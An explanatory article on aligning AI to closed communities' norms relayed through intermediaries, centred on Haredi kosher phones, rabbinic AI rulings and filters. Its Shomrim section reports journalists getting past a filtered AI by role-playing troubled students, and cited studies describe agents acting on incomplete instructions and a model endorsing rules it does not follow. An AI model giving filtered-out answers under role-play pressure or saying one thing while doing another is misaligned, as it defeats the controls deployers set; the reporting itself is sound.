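# Aligning AI to a community's values when its authorities will not talk to the builders

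## Who decides, who carries the message and who builds

Aligning an AI system to a community's values means getting the system to act as that community's norms require. Most methods rely on someone who can speak for the community to meet the developers, or at least answer their questions. In many cases nobody will. Rabbis may rule on a chatbot through a committee, elders may speak through a community organisation, a regulator may leave the detail to a standards body, and a court publishes its opinions but says nothing more. No established research field is named after this problem. The evidence comes from a few documented cases and from neighbouring subjects such as software requirements, interpreting and proxy decisions, so the setting of each finding matters.

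The *authority* is the person or body whose judgement settles what the community's norms require. The *builder* is whoever trains, configures or deploys the AI system. This is often more than one firm, as when one company trains a model and another sets it up for a particular office. *Intermediaries* carry messages between the authority and the builder, and a requirement that reaches the builder through at least one of them is a *relayed requirement*. A *surrogate* is someone the builder consults in place of the authority, such as a scholar of the religion or a former member of the community. Unlike an intermediary, a surrogate brings no message from the authority.

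The arrangement is much older than AI. Fox News' *Shiite Cleric Seen as Iraq's Most Influential Leader* reports that in 2003 Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shiite cleric, received few visitors and refused to meet Paul Bremer, the head of the American occupation administration. His views on who should write the new constitution still reached Bremer. The history blog Musings on Iraq (2013) recounts that the Kurdish leader Massoud Barzani visited Sistani in June, that a fatwa (a religious ruling) demanding an elected drafting body followed at the end of the month, and that the UN envoy Sergio Vieira de Mello also saw Sistani and told Bremer to listen. Bremer refused, saying that Sistani was telling different people different things. That may have been true, but the visitors may also have reported one view in different words, and Bremer, who had not been present, could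 not tell which. He did have the fatwa, a written ruling on the question in dispute. In 2005 an elected assembly drafted the constitution.

### Norms come down, descriptions go up

Intermediaries carry the authority's norms to the builders and descriptions of the technology to the authority, which can only rule on what has been described to it. *What is fatwa?*, from Egypt's fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, makes a full understanding of the question the first stage of a ruling and requires the mufti to ask the inquirer about time, place, people and prevailing conditions. When the inquirer is an intermediary, the mufti is questioning someone who may not know how the system works.

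A dispute over Sabbath elevators illustrates how much a ruling can depend on the technical description that rabbis receive. These elevators stop at floors automatically, so that observant Jews need not press a button on the Sabbath. In autumn 2009 four leading rabbis of the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) public came out against them. In the published text, *Psak Halochoh*, the first two signatories explain that technicians and engineers had given them an opinion in writing and in person, and that it had become clear to them that a passenger causes forbidden work whether going up or down. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *Ask the Rabbi* pointed out that nothing in elevator technology had changed to prompt a new controversy. Ynetnews reported that other rabbis had also heard professional opinions and were more lenient about riding up. Those rabbis said that one of the four, Rabbi Yosef Sholom Elyashiv, had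 permitted the elevators until recently. The first two signatories gave a new technical description as their reason, but the rabbis may have differed over the law as well as the facts, for instance over how much of what an elevator does counts as the passenger's own act.

An AI system is harder to describe than an elevator. One committee hears about a program that drafts business letters and another about a machine that will talk with anybody about anything, though both are ruling on the same product. Some authorities are trying to depend less on what others tell them. *איך פוסקים הלכה על AI?* (Amar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Zomet Institute, an Israeli centre for Jewish law and technology, graduated the first class of a course on both subjects for rabbis, some of them Haredi.

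### Why authorities do not talk to builders

The most visible reason authorities will not talk to AI builders is separation from outsiders. The Skver Hasidim, a strict ultra-Orthodox group, banned AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and called it a "window into heresy", according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026). A leader who has forbidden a product to his followers can hardly be seen advising its makers. Rank and protocol can also prevent direct contact, without any hostility. At the court of an Akan chief in Ghana, visitors traditionally address the chief through a spokesman, the *okyeame*, who also delivers the reply. Judges may face legal limits on giving advance opinions, and in 1793 the justices of the US Supreme Court declined to give one even to President Washington.

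The rabbis made their distrust plain in the elevator text, where they told readers not to rely on any institute that certifies the equipment. Such institutes know both the machinery and the law, and would otherwise be the natural go-betweens. Some authorities refuse to talk to certain outsiders. Sistani would not see Bremer, but in the same months he saw a Kurdish politician and a UN envoy. Elders who decline to discuss a matter with outsiders may intend their silence as the answer.

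What a builder can do next depends on why the authorities will not talk. If protocol prevents direct contact, there is usually a proper channel to use instead. If a court does not give advice, the builder can still read its published decisions. Authorities who distrust one messenger may trust another. If they have simply refused, there may be nothing left to ask them.

Some religious figures do meet builders. ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quietly brought together clergy from around the world in 2026 to discuss how people should treat its system, and how Rabbi Moïse Navon, formerly a senior figure at the technology company Mobileye, put his objections directly to the founders. But a rabbi who comes to such a meeting is unlikely to belong to a community that keeps away from builders, so he would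 be a surrogate for the Skver Hasidim.

### What the builder writes down

The *specification* is the written rules, examples or training targets that tell the system how to behave. Current chat systems combine several forms of it. System instructions are text that the deploying business places ahead of every conversation. The model developer's written principles take precedence over these instructions. Those in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) include hard rules that no customer can override, defaults that serve as a "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference, and worked examples of good and bad answers. Training examples pair a request with an approved response. Filters are separate programs that check what goes in or comes out. Many learn what to flag from labelled examples, but the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reads the developer's written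 policy each time it runs, so the developer can revise the policy without retraining it.

A community's rule usually enters near the bottom of this stack, as system instructions or as a filter's policy. None of the forms contains more of the authority's purpose than somebody wrote down, and OpenAI says the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. Developers do try to get models to look past the wording. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask when an ambiguity is genuine. It also asks Claude to assume that the business behind the instructions is not present in the conversation, and to give unexplained restrictions the benefit of the doubt if a legitimate business reason is plausible. This works well for an airline that forbids talk of the weather, probably because it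 does not want to seem to be predicting delays. But if a rule has a religious reason, the model is likely to assume a commercial one, and will then use the wrong reason to extend the rule to new cases.

Models are more likely to supply a requirement missing from a specification when that requirement is ordinary. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested models that are now old on tasks such as travel advice and product descriptions. The models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that the instructions omitted. They met 70.7% of the omitted format requirements, but only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. A closed community's norms are often conditional and seldom ordinary.

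Newer models have not removed the problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) on 48 tasks, in versions with and without the relevant details. When every restriction was stated, the agents complied in 98.7% of runs. When the restrictions were left out, they complied in only 4.7%, but finished the work just as often, in 77.5% of runs. The researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, so the 4.7% does not estimate everyday behaviour. However, the finished work gave no sign that anything was missing, and that finding does apply outside the test.

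The systems also do not reliably ask when instructions are missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed agents to ask a question instead of acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in a simulated web shop, but only 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory. When building websites, models also tend to start work on an incomplete brief as if it were complete, according to *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026).

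Training examples also have a weakness, because one set of examples can fit two motives. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples from an invented shipping game in which the charter and the highest profit always pointed to the same choice. On new cases where the two called for different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation the model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before, so a builder learns little by asking a finished system whether it accepts the community's rule. The model also often failed to follow clauses that appeared in the documents but not in the game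 examples. After training on examples of five clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time.

### An invented case: the office assistant

In an invented example, a closed community's businesses want a chat assistant for office work. The community's authority is a senior rabbi who does not meet technology companies. A committee asks him about the product, and he answers that the assistant is "for earning a living, not for conversation". The committee passes his answer to the firm that will configure the assistant. In a similar real case, prominent Israeli rabbis warned in August 2026 against browsing websites that a person does not need for a livelihood, as Arutz 7 reported in *רב ליטאי* (2026).

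The sentence has at least three *candidate readings*, meanings that fit the requirement as relayed, even though it sounds clear. It may ban a list of topics, such as news and entertainment. It may ban open-ended conversation on any topic, so that every exchange must be a task with an end. Or it may restrict who can use the assistant, allowing only people who hold a licence showing that their work requires it. Models seldom point out such ambiguities. In five cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction depended on a verb with two practical meanings, such as "finalize", which can mean saving a message or sending it, and no model pointed this out to the user.

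A *test case* is a concrete situation with a yes or no verdict. Four of them are enough to separate the readings:

| Test case | Listed topics banned | Open-ended conversation banned | Licensed users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed bookkeeper wants a payment reminder drafted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A licensed bookkeeper chats about how the week has gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A licensed shopkeeper asks for the election date, a listed topic, to plan deliveries | No | Yes | Yes |
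| An unlicensed apprentice wants a supplier's email translated | Yes | Yes | No |

A *ruling* is the authority's own verdict on a stated case. Rulings on the last three rows would show which reading he meant, or whether he meant more than one. If he said "no" to both the chat and the apprentice, for example, that would suggest he meant two restrictions.

### Specification quality and four kinds of error

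*Specification quality* is the share of test cases on which the specification's verdict matches the one the authority would give. If the specification doesn't cover a case, the system's default behavior counts as the specification's verdict.

The number depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Suppose the rabbi meant to ban open-ended conversation, but the firm wrote a list of banned topics. The firm's specification matches his intent on two of the four cases above, a quality of 50%. On a hundred cases made up of 97 payment reminders and the last three rows of the table, it matches his intent on 98, even though the firm has misread him just as badly.

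A model's obedience to a specification also doesn't show that the specification is good. OpenAI publishes scenario tests that compare its models' behaviour with its Model Spec, but a system could pass every such test while following a text that the authority would reject. Comparing models with one another is an easy way to find unclear passages. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which covers twelve models and more than 300,000 scenarios, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent where the models disagreed strongly. But agreement between models is weaker evidence that a passage is clear, because they may all share the same ordinary reading of a sentence that the community uses in its own way.

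A specification can depart from what the authority decided by *omission*, *addition*, *changed meaning* or *false precision*. It is an omission if the rabbi also said "in working hours" and the committee's letter left that out, so that the assistant answers at midnight, when he would have said no. It is an addition if the committee, to be safe, includes a ban on images that he never asked for, and a packaging designer loses a legitimate use. The meaning changes if "conversation" reaches the firm as "chat window", and the firm removes the window but lets staff reach the same model by email.

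The builder's typical mistake is false precision, because software needs a definite condition and the authority gave none. The firm turns "not for conversation" into a limit of ten messages a session, which blocks a contract query that needs fourteen messages but allows nine messages of gossip. This may be the hardest of the four errors to notice, because a number looks like an answer and nobody thinks to check it with the authority.

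There is some evidence on which errors do the most harm, though only from software agents. When Huang and colleagues made the restrictions ambiguous, compliance was 46.6%, compared with 4.7% when the restrictions were removed. An intermediary who drops an unclear phrase may therefore do more harm than one who passes it on as it is. Additions that each look harmless can also do damage. In tests by Yang and colleagues, performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the instructions grew longer.

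## Kosher phones and AI filters in ultra-Orthodox communities

Haredi rabbis have been sending requirements to technology companies for about twenty years, first for mobile phones and lately for AI. This is the best documented case of a closed community's norms being built into machines through intermediaries. But most of the documents come from critics, journalists and officials, and few come from the people who draw up the restrictions.

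### How a kosher phone works

Haredi rabbis at first banned the internet outright. They later let individuals use it to earn a living, and then accepted filtered connections, according to *Haredi Society and the Internet* (2022) from INSS, an Israeli security research institute. For mobile phones, they turned to a new body, the Rabbinical Committee for Communications. *עמותת וועדת הרבנים לענייני תקשורת* (Rappaport, 2020), a student policy paper written for the communications minister Yoaz Hendel, dates both the committee and its "kosher" phone to 2005. The phone makes calls but cannot browse the web or exchange text messages. Within three years about 190,000 people used one, and by 2024 The Jerusalem Post put the number at about 600,000.

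The committee's power comes from contracts. Persico (2025), in *מנגנוני שליטה בחברה החרדית*, lists five things the committee controls. Phone companies reserve ranges of numbers for it, importers bring it handsets to approve, and only its SIM cards work in those handsets. The companies agreed among themselves not to let customers take a kosher number to an ordinary phone. The committee can also have any number blocked, so kosher phones cannot reach it. Persico is a critic. Hillel, an organisation that helps people leave Haredi life and whose own line the committee has blocked, took part in the project, and Hendel sat on its advisory council. But Persico's account of how the blocking works agrees with Rappaport's and largely with what a phone company has said in its own defence.

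According to Rappaport, the committee used a direct link to the companies' systems to enter numbers it wanted blocked. It did not have to give a reason, and the companies did not have to tell the number's owner. An owner who found out could send a form to the committee's office. The kosher phone's user had already consented, because the contract for a kosher line includes a clause accepting the committee's blocks.

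The specification is therefore a list of blocked phone numbers. A machine can follow it perfectly, and a phone company can easily confirm that a listed number does not connect. But the company cannot tell from the list whether a number belongs on it.

It is also unclear how much of the list any senior rabbi decided. Rabbi Elyashiv, one of the four who opposed Sabbath elevators, ruled in 2007 that schools should refuse children whose parents had unapproved phones. His ruling settled what kind of phone a family needed, but the committee, whose members Persico describes as community activists, chose the numbers. Neither Persico nor Rappaport cites a senior rabbi's ruling on any particular line.

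### The blocked helplines

The phones were originally meant to keep people away from the internet and sex lines, but the committee also blocked many other services. Rappaport's list of blocked services, drawn partly from complaints to the ministry, includes hotlines for victims of sexual assault, a mental health crisis line, a child protection association and a line for Holocaust survivors that took 8,000 calls a year. It also includes a food charity for people with coeliac disease, a municipal job service, the Health Ministry's coronavirus line and a line that gave out the results of rabbinical ordination exams. Blocks lasted from a week to a year or more.

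Some of these blocks may have been deliberate policy. According to Religion News Service's *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* (2022), the rabbis prefer to deal with sexual and domestic violence inside the community. No similar reason is obvious for blocking ordination results, or the synagogues that Persico says were also on the list. Those could be mistakes, or the committee could have had interests of its own. A phone company can't tell from the number alone why it was blocked.

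The companies did not apply the list uniformly. Yuval Gideon, a lawyer for Haredi plaintiffs, told Somfalvi and Lukash, in *'Kosher' phones blocking sex abuse helplines*, that some operators connected calls to the abuse hotlines and others did not. He also said there was no way to appeal, which suggests that the form Rappaport describes was of little use. The committee did not respond to him or to the reporters.

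Many users wanted a better filter rather than none. In January 2019 more than 50,000 people signed a telephone petition to the communications minister before the committee blocked the petition line as well. They asked to keep hearing Torah lessons, family message lines and medical information, and wanted the companies to block a line only after somebody had checked that it was unsuitable. The ministry usually told people who complained that the committee was independent, that the ministry did not interfere in its decisions, and that they should telephone the committee.

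### Hendel's reform and what became of it

Hendel changed that policy in July 2021. The Jerusalem Post reported that his new rules prohibited blocking the numbers of welfare services and state institutions, including health insurers' call centres. Phone companies had to document each request from the committee and the reason it gave. They also had to publish the blocked numbers and name the institution or business each belonged to.

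Recorded reasons would have helped people tell policy from error. If the committee had written "sexual content" beside a rape crisis line, anybody could have seen the mistake. If it had written that the community handles such cases itself, the state could have decided whether to allow that. A published list without reasons only shows that a line is blocked. The rule was weak, however, because the companies recorded whatever reason the committee gave, and the committee could give the same one every time.

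The second part of the reform caused far more anger. Hendel wanted people to be able to keep a kosher number when they moved to an ordinary phone. *What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?* (2022), in the Haredi journal Tzarich Iyun, recounts that dozens of senior rabbis went to his office in November 2021 to argue against it. This was remarkable because politicians usually visit the rabbis. It shows that these authorities will talk to an outsider when they think enough is at stake, though they came to protect the kosher number.

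Hendel adopted the rule in April 2022, to take effect on 31 July. Israel National News reported that the committee petitioned the Supreme Court, which suspended the change for several months. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, an opinion piece from a Jerusalem policy institute, correctly predicted that the delay would end the reform. After a new government took office, Israel National News reported, its communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, announced that he would cancel the reform, which he called an attempt to interfere in how people choose to use their phones.

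In July 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, enacted the ban on moving kosher numbers to ordinary phones. The law kept some of Hendel's transparency measures. By Persico's account, it ended the committee's direct access to company databases and required the companies to publish detailed criteria for blocking. It protected the lines of political parties and, for the time being, those of aid organisations with at least 250,000 shekels in state funding. The minister was to draw up a permanent list of protected helplines.

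The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 572 מישיבת ועדת הכלכלה* (2025), the minutes of an Economics Committee meeting, shows how legislators approached the question of which helplines to protect. Under one route in the draft, a helpline had to receive at least 100,000 shekels a year from the state and answer calls eight hours a day. The chairman, David Bitan, proposed cutting the requirement to six hours and protecting lines that answered round the clock, whatever their funding. The law already protected certain short national numbers, but a representative of the rape crisis centres pointed out that the centre for Haredi society did not have one. Funding and opening hours are easy to check, but they are poor evidence of whether a Haredi caller needs the line, and a small service that the community trusts could fail both tests.

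In 2026 Army Radio reported that phone companies had blocked tens of thousands of numbers, affecting about half a million Haredim. According to The Jerusalem Post, the organisations cut off included a suicide prevention hotline, the Child Welfare Council and the military courts. One operator, Rami Levy Communications, replied that it "does not determine the scope of the blockings", does not initiate them and gains nothing from them. It said the committee decides at its own discretion, under agreements subscribers have signed, and the company regularly publishes the list of blocked numbers. The other companies Army Radio approached did not respond.

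Rami Levy's reply fits what Rappaport found about who chooses the numbers. But the company signed the contract, and its equipment blocks the call. Learning that someone else made the decision does little for a caller who cannot reach a crisis line, especially if the committee does not respond.

### Why Rabbi Edelstein backed a rival committee

In 2022 Rabbi Gershon Edelstein, a leader of the non-Hasidic Haredim, set up a second body to certify phones. *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body* (Green, 2022), from a Haredi news site that plainly takes his side, describes the old committee as controlled by Ger, a large Hasidic group. It reports that the rabbis around Edelstein first tried to reach an agreement with the old committee but concluded that it did not want to look after the needs of all the communities. The new body intended to sign contracts that complied with Hendel's rules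 while trying to get those rules cancelled.

Both committees wanted kosher phones and opposed the reform, but they disagreed about who should convey the norm to the phone companies. Two committees would have meant two lists for a company, each backed by eminent rabbis. Rappaport had already found that the companies were afraid to sign with any other committee. Persico believes the 2024 law was intended partly to stop new bodies from setting up their own number ranges. A single committee is simpler for the companies to deal with, but it leaves them without a second list that might reveal a strange entry in the first.

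### What the rabbis decided about AI

The Skver Hasidim chose the simplest policy, a total ban. In 2023 more than a dozen of their rabbis signed a letter prohibiting AI "in any shape and form, even by phone", according to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*. They named OpenAI and described the danger as unlimited access to heresy and abominations. A total ban avoids the need to define permitted uses, but somebody still has to decide what counts as AI now that it is built into search engines, customer service lines and office software.

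On 4 January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas (religious academies) met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Israel National News reported that they had learned people could reach AI services by calling or texting from a phone with no internet, and that the United States has no counterpart to the Israeli committee that could block the numbers. They planned a communal fast, followed by technical measures such as promoting phones that block AI automatically.

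Their reasons went well beyond forbidden content. One rabbi told Keene (*These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*) that people used to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear will not cope with friction at home. Another leader objected to getting a Torah talk for the Sabbath table by pressing a button, on the grounds that the work of reading and questioning is part of what makes study holy. A filter that searches for heresy would let a pious talk through, and a builder given only the list of banned subjects would not learn about either objection.

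No central body governs Haredi Jews, so the Lakewood decisions bound only those who accepted them. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredi groups mocked the idea of a ban and argued that AI has kosher uses. The community site Let's Talk Tech listed kosher phones whose makers had added AI blocking through software updates, and reminded owners that the block works properly only if they install the updates. In May the head of the Satmar Hasidim warned in an emergency broadcast that even a kosher phone could connect to "impurity" in a moment.

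The February 2026 letter from the rabbis of Ger is the most useful of these decisions to anyone building a system, because it permits some use. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, gives the letter's terms as reported by a Haredi outlet. Followers may not have any kind of dialogue with an AI model on their phones. They may not use software that allows free interaction with a chatbot, even to earn a living. They may make limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical output without free conversation, under the guidelines of a dedicated oversight centre.

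Israel National News' brief on the Ger letter, *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026), reports only that the rabbis called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and absolutely forbade any interaction with it. Someone working from the brief would block every tool, including those that Spiriton reports as permitted.

### From ruling to filter

Haredi filter companies sell internet access that meets religious standards, and customers who need AI for work now expect these companies to make it safely available. The company whose filter Shomrim tested says on its website that it controls what certain chatbots will discuss by putting its instructions "directly into the AI engine itself". The company did not build the engine, so this most likely means adding text that the model reads together with the user's question. This text would be a form of the system instructions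 described in the previous section, written by a firm that belongs to neither the rabbis nor the developer.

A blocked phone number never connects, but a general model has to interpret these instructions, weigh them against its developer's rules and apply them to questions nobody foresaw. A Haredi man whom Spiriton calls David said that people "throw prompts at the AI model" to shape its answers, and that this works only some of the time. His own filter had tried to stop him asking about Jewish law at all.

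This method does not fit the Ger letter well. The letter rules out free conversation on any subject, so a chatbot that refuses forbidden topics still breaks the rule. A form with fixed fields that returns a translated invoice would come much closer to complying. Other rabbis set different limits. David described a yeshiva head who distinguished between using the internet to earn a living and using it to shop, which depends on the user's purpose. These differences are real examples of the competing readings in the invented case of the office assistant, and a filter company with customers from several communities may have to serve all of them with one product.

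### What Shomrim's test found

For the investigation published in April 2026, Shomrim questioned an AI model on a PC at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The centre serves residents who have no computer at home. Its machines had the strictest level of Haredi filtering, which had previously allowed only email and government websites.

The reporters got past the filter when they wrote as a troubled yeshiva student might. In one message, they posed as a man who thought he was attracted to men and feared being sent to conversion therapy. Other messages were about the existence of God, service in the Israeli army and leaving the community.

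The model told the first student that many people go through similar experiences, warned him about conversion therapy and explained how to contact support groups. It also encouraged him to think more independently of his community. On the existence of God, it described several theologies, including some without a supreme being. The student who asked about the army had written that all his rabbis forbade it, but the model encouraged him to enlist and gave him contact details. It told a student who was afraid that leaving would hurt his family that he also deserved "to live your truth".

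The answer about the army was an argument from Jewish law. It quoted the rule that everyone goes out in a commanded war, even a groom from his chamber, and presented the rule as clear and without exceptions. Haredi leaders know the rule but do not apply it to their students in this way. A filter for secular or indecent material would not be expected to block a quotation from a sacred source.

A more balanced answer might not have satisfied the rabbis either. Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi authority on Jewish law, complained to Spiriton that AI presents every opinion and leaves people to pick the easiest. He said he would never tell a questioner about the opposing views and let him do as he liked. Most developers would consider a fair survey of opinions good behaviour, but to Chuta the AI is taking over the rabbi's job and doing it wrongly.

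The journalists tested only one filter and were trying to get past it, so the test does not show how often an ordinary user would see such answers. It also does not show which part failed, because the company's instructions are not public. The model resisted some of the subjects at first, so the instructions probably covered them but later stopped working. Nobody may have thought to forbid the religious argument for enlisting. Instructions that stop working need better enforcement, while a missing rule means going back to the rabbis.

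### Who knew what

The table shows what each party knew, decided and could check. The entries for the filter company and the model developer are partly inferred from how such products work.

| Party | Knew | Decided | Could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior rabbis | The norm and their reasons for it | Whether followers may use a product, and for what | What followers and activists reported to them |
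| Rabbinical Committee | Its reason for each block | Which phones and numbers to allow | Its own list and the complaints it received |
| Phone company | The list, and under Hendel's rules the stated reasons | Whether to sign the contract | Whether a listed number was unreachable |
| Filter company | The published rulings and its own instructions | Which AI sites to open and what to tell the model | Answers to the questions it thought of trying |
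| Model developer | Its own rules, and probably nothing of the ruling | How the model treats added instructions | General behaviour, but not whether it fits this norm |
| User | Which calls and answers came through | Whether to keep the filter | Whether an answer matched what their own rabbi taught |

Users were in the best position to notice mistakes, but had much more reason to report some than others. People who cannot reach a Torah lesson or a clinic complain, and 50,000 of them signed a petition. A student who receives a forbidden but comforting answer has little reason to report it. A filter company that relies on complaints will therefore mostly hear that it blocks too much, and may loosen a filter that is already letting through what the rabbis most wanted to stop.

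Rabbis can learn of such cases late and by accident. Chuta heard of one when a man at his yeshiva told him that he and his wife had not spoken for four months because she now confided in an AI. Nothing in that story suggests a filter would have classified the conversations as forbidden.

### The argument inside the community

Supporters of the kosher phone defend it as a way to keep the community separate, as well as protection from bad content. Rabbi Menachem Stein, a prominent campaigner against other phones, compared the kosher number to a skullcap: when it appears on his screen, he knows the caller is "one of us". Another rabbi at the meeting with Hendel willingly called the phone a kind of ghetto and said the Haredi public wished to go on living that way. If separation is the purpose, inconvenience to outsiders, and even some to members, is part of the design. An engineer who assumed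 the purpose was only to block pornography would keep removing restrictions that these rabbis value.

Haredi politicians also defended the 2024 law by saying that people are free to join the arrangement or stay out, and that many wanted it. JPPI, the institute that opposed them, concedes that joining is voluntary but points out that Haredi schools turn away children whose parents have non-kosher phone numbers. It argues that families who want to remain in the community therefore have little choice.

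There is some evidence that filtering achieves its aims. INSS cites a 2020 government survey in which 70% of Haredim had no mobile phone with internet access and 85% stayed off social networks, and a research firm's finding that about 78% of home connections were filtered. The share using mobile internet doubled from 15% to 30% after two leading rabbis permitted a filtered version for work in 2014, which INSS takes as a sign that most people follow their rabbis' rules. The figures probably overstate compliance somewhat, since respondents have good reason not to admit to having a smartphone. Tzarich Iyun, a Haredi journal, reported that carrying two phones, one kosher and one not, was practically the norm in some respectable communities, and argued that the kosher number had become an almost meaningless symbol.

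Many Haredim support restriction but criticise how it is done. Esty Shushan, who founded a Haredi feminist organisation, told Religion News Service that emergency numbers should never be blocked, but that she wished she did not have to use a smartphone. A reader of Tzarich Iyun described the relief of living without constant notifications. In a June 2024 survey that Persico cites, 57% of kosher phone users wanted to be able to take their number elsewhere and 29% opposed it. *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* (2025), a study of 1,905 posts about the reform on a Haredi forum, found that members saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power.

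The disagreement over AI is similar. Chuta vehemently opposes it, but two of his daughters, a designer and an accountant, use it at work. Malki, 21, who left a Hasidic community about a year before she spoke to Spiriton, said she could not imagine having gone through it without AI, which answered questions she dared not ask anyone else. Her rabbis would consider those conversations the harm that the filter is meant to prevent.

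Stricter filtering may not prevent them. David said that several of his friends had removed their strict filters because the filters made AI useless for work, and those friends now follow the rabbis' restrictions only as far as they choose to.

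## What is lost and what is added when requirements are relayed

Honest, careful intermediaries can still relay something the authority never decided. The news brief on the Ger letter left out the permission for filtered tools, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead. Some intermediaries do change messages on purpose, but honest mistakes alone can do a lot of damage.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a closed authority's ruling reaches an AI system intact. The nearest evidence comes from software companies, hospitals and laboratory experiments. In several of these settings, researchers could compare the relayed message with the original, which a builder usually cannot do.

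### Software teams that never meet the customer

Software developers often learn what customers want secondhand. Keil and Carmel (1995), in *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, visited 17 companies and collected data on 31 projects. They asked each manager for one project that had gone relatively well and one that had gone relatively badly, and got 14 complete pairs. For each project they counted the "links" through which customers and developers exchanged information, such as interviews, prototypes, support lines and sales staff. In 11 of the 14 pairs, the more successful project had more links. The successful projects averaged 5.4 links and the others 3.2.

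Ten of the 14 less successful projects had at most one direct link between developers and customers. Among companies that sold packaged software, Keil and Carmel found as many as six layers of people between customer and developer. More than 90% of the packaged-software projects relied to some extent on sales and marketing staff, even though managers of the successful ones rated that link only 2.8 out of 5 for improving the product. For software built for a single organisation, managers of successful projects also rated an in-house technical go-between 2.8, but they rated workshops that brought users and developers together 5.0.

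Relying on surrogates for a system's users also caused trouble. A hotel chain wanted to start running its worldwide conference itself. The employee who would use the new system had little experience of the work, so the developers took their requirements from the outside consultant who had managed the conference before, and the system did not satisfy the customer. An airline's developers consulted only the agents who handled international flights, although a much larger group of domestic agents would also use the system. The consultant and the international agents may have described their own work accurately. A builder who asks a scholar from one Hasidic group about the rules of another runs the same risk.

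These figures have serious limits. The managers chose the projects, decided what counted as success and rated the links. Keil and Carmel noticed that managers tended to rate a link lower if the project had gone badly. A project that is going well may also attract more contact with customers, so the correlation does not show that the links caused the success. The main recommendation, to replace indirect links with direct ones, does not help a builder when the community's authority will not meet anyone.

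Telephone support lines were one indirect link that did work well. Managers of successful packaged-software projects rated them 4.3 out of 5, the highest score for any link in that group. Their companies had invested heavily in the support staff, and the managers trusted the staff to know the product and find out what customers wanted. At two companies that made programming tools, support staff worked so closely with the developers that managers saw them as part of the development team. Keil and Carmel suggest that direct contact may also matter less for improving an existing product than for designing a new one. Another possible reason is that callers bring specific problems. A support worker who reports that a customer could not print an invoice has less to interpret than a salesman who reports that customers want something simpler.

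Many software teams get their requirements through a product owner, an employee who represents the customer to the team. For *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019), Dasanayake, Aaramaa and colleagues interviewed 15 people who each acted as architect for a different team at a European software company. Most were connected to the people who gathered requirements only through the product owner. The interviewees described information passing through several units before it reached them, with a chance of distortion at each handover. Some requirements arrived as a name with no explanation, and testers had to guess what the feature should do. One interviewee was working with a third product owner in three years and complained that the product owners did not know the product. Dasanayake and colleagues recorded these opinions but did not compare the requirements with what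 customers had asked for.

Some builders are less separated from their customers. Palomares, Franch and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies for *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021). They found that customers often helped work out the requirements, except at companies that developed products for a general market. Most of these practitioners could therefore correct an intermediary's mistake by asking the customer.

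### How quickly a verdict decays

A simple model shows why the number of intermediaries matters. Suppose the authority gives a yes or no ruling on one test case. Each relay passes on the verdict it received with probability p, and otherwise passes on the opposite. After n relays, the probability that the builder has the right verdict is

(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

To see why, let q be the probability that the verdict is right before a relay, and p the probability that the relay preserves it. The probability that it is right afterwards is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), because a relay can either keep a right verdict or reverse a wrong one. Each relay therefore multiplies the verdict's advantage over a coin toss, q − ½, by 2p − 1. If the verdict starts out right and p is 0.9, that factor is 0.8, and the builder has the right verdict with probability 0.90 after one relay, 0.76 after three and 0.63 after six.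 For the builder to have the right verdict 90% of the time after six relays, each relay would have to preserve it about 98% of the time.

The formula assumes that a relay is as likely to turn a yes into a no as the reverse. Cautious intermediaries will more often err towards prohibition. Suppose each of them turns 15% of permissions into prohibitions but only 5% of prohibitions into permissions. If half the rulings are permissions, the overall accuracy is the same as before, but the permissions suffer much more:

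| Relays | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the authority said yes | Accuracy when the authority said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

A permission relayed six times by cautious intermediaries is more likely than not to reach the builder as a prohibition. If the chain were much longer, the intermediaries' habits alone would determine the result, and the builder would hear "no" three times out of four whatever the authority had said.

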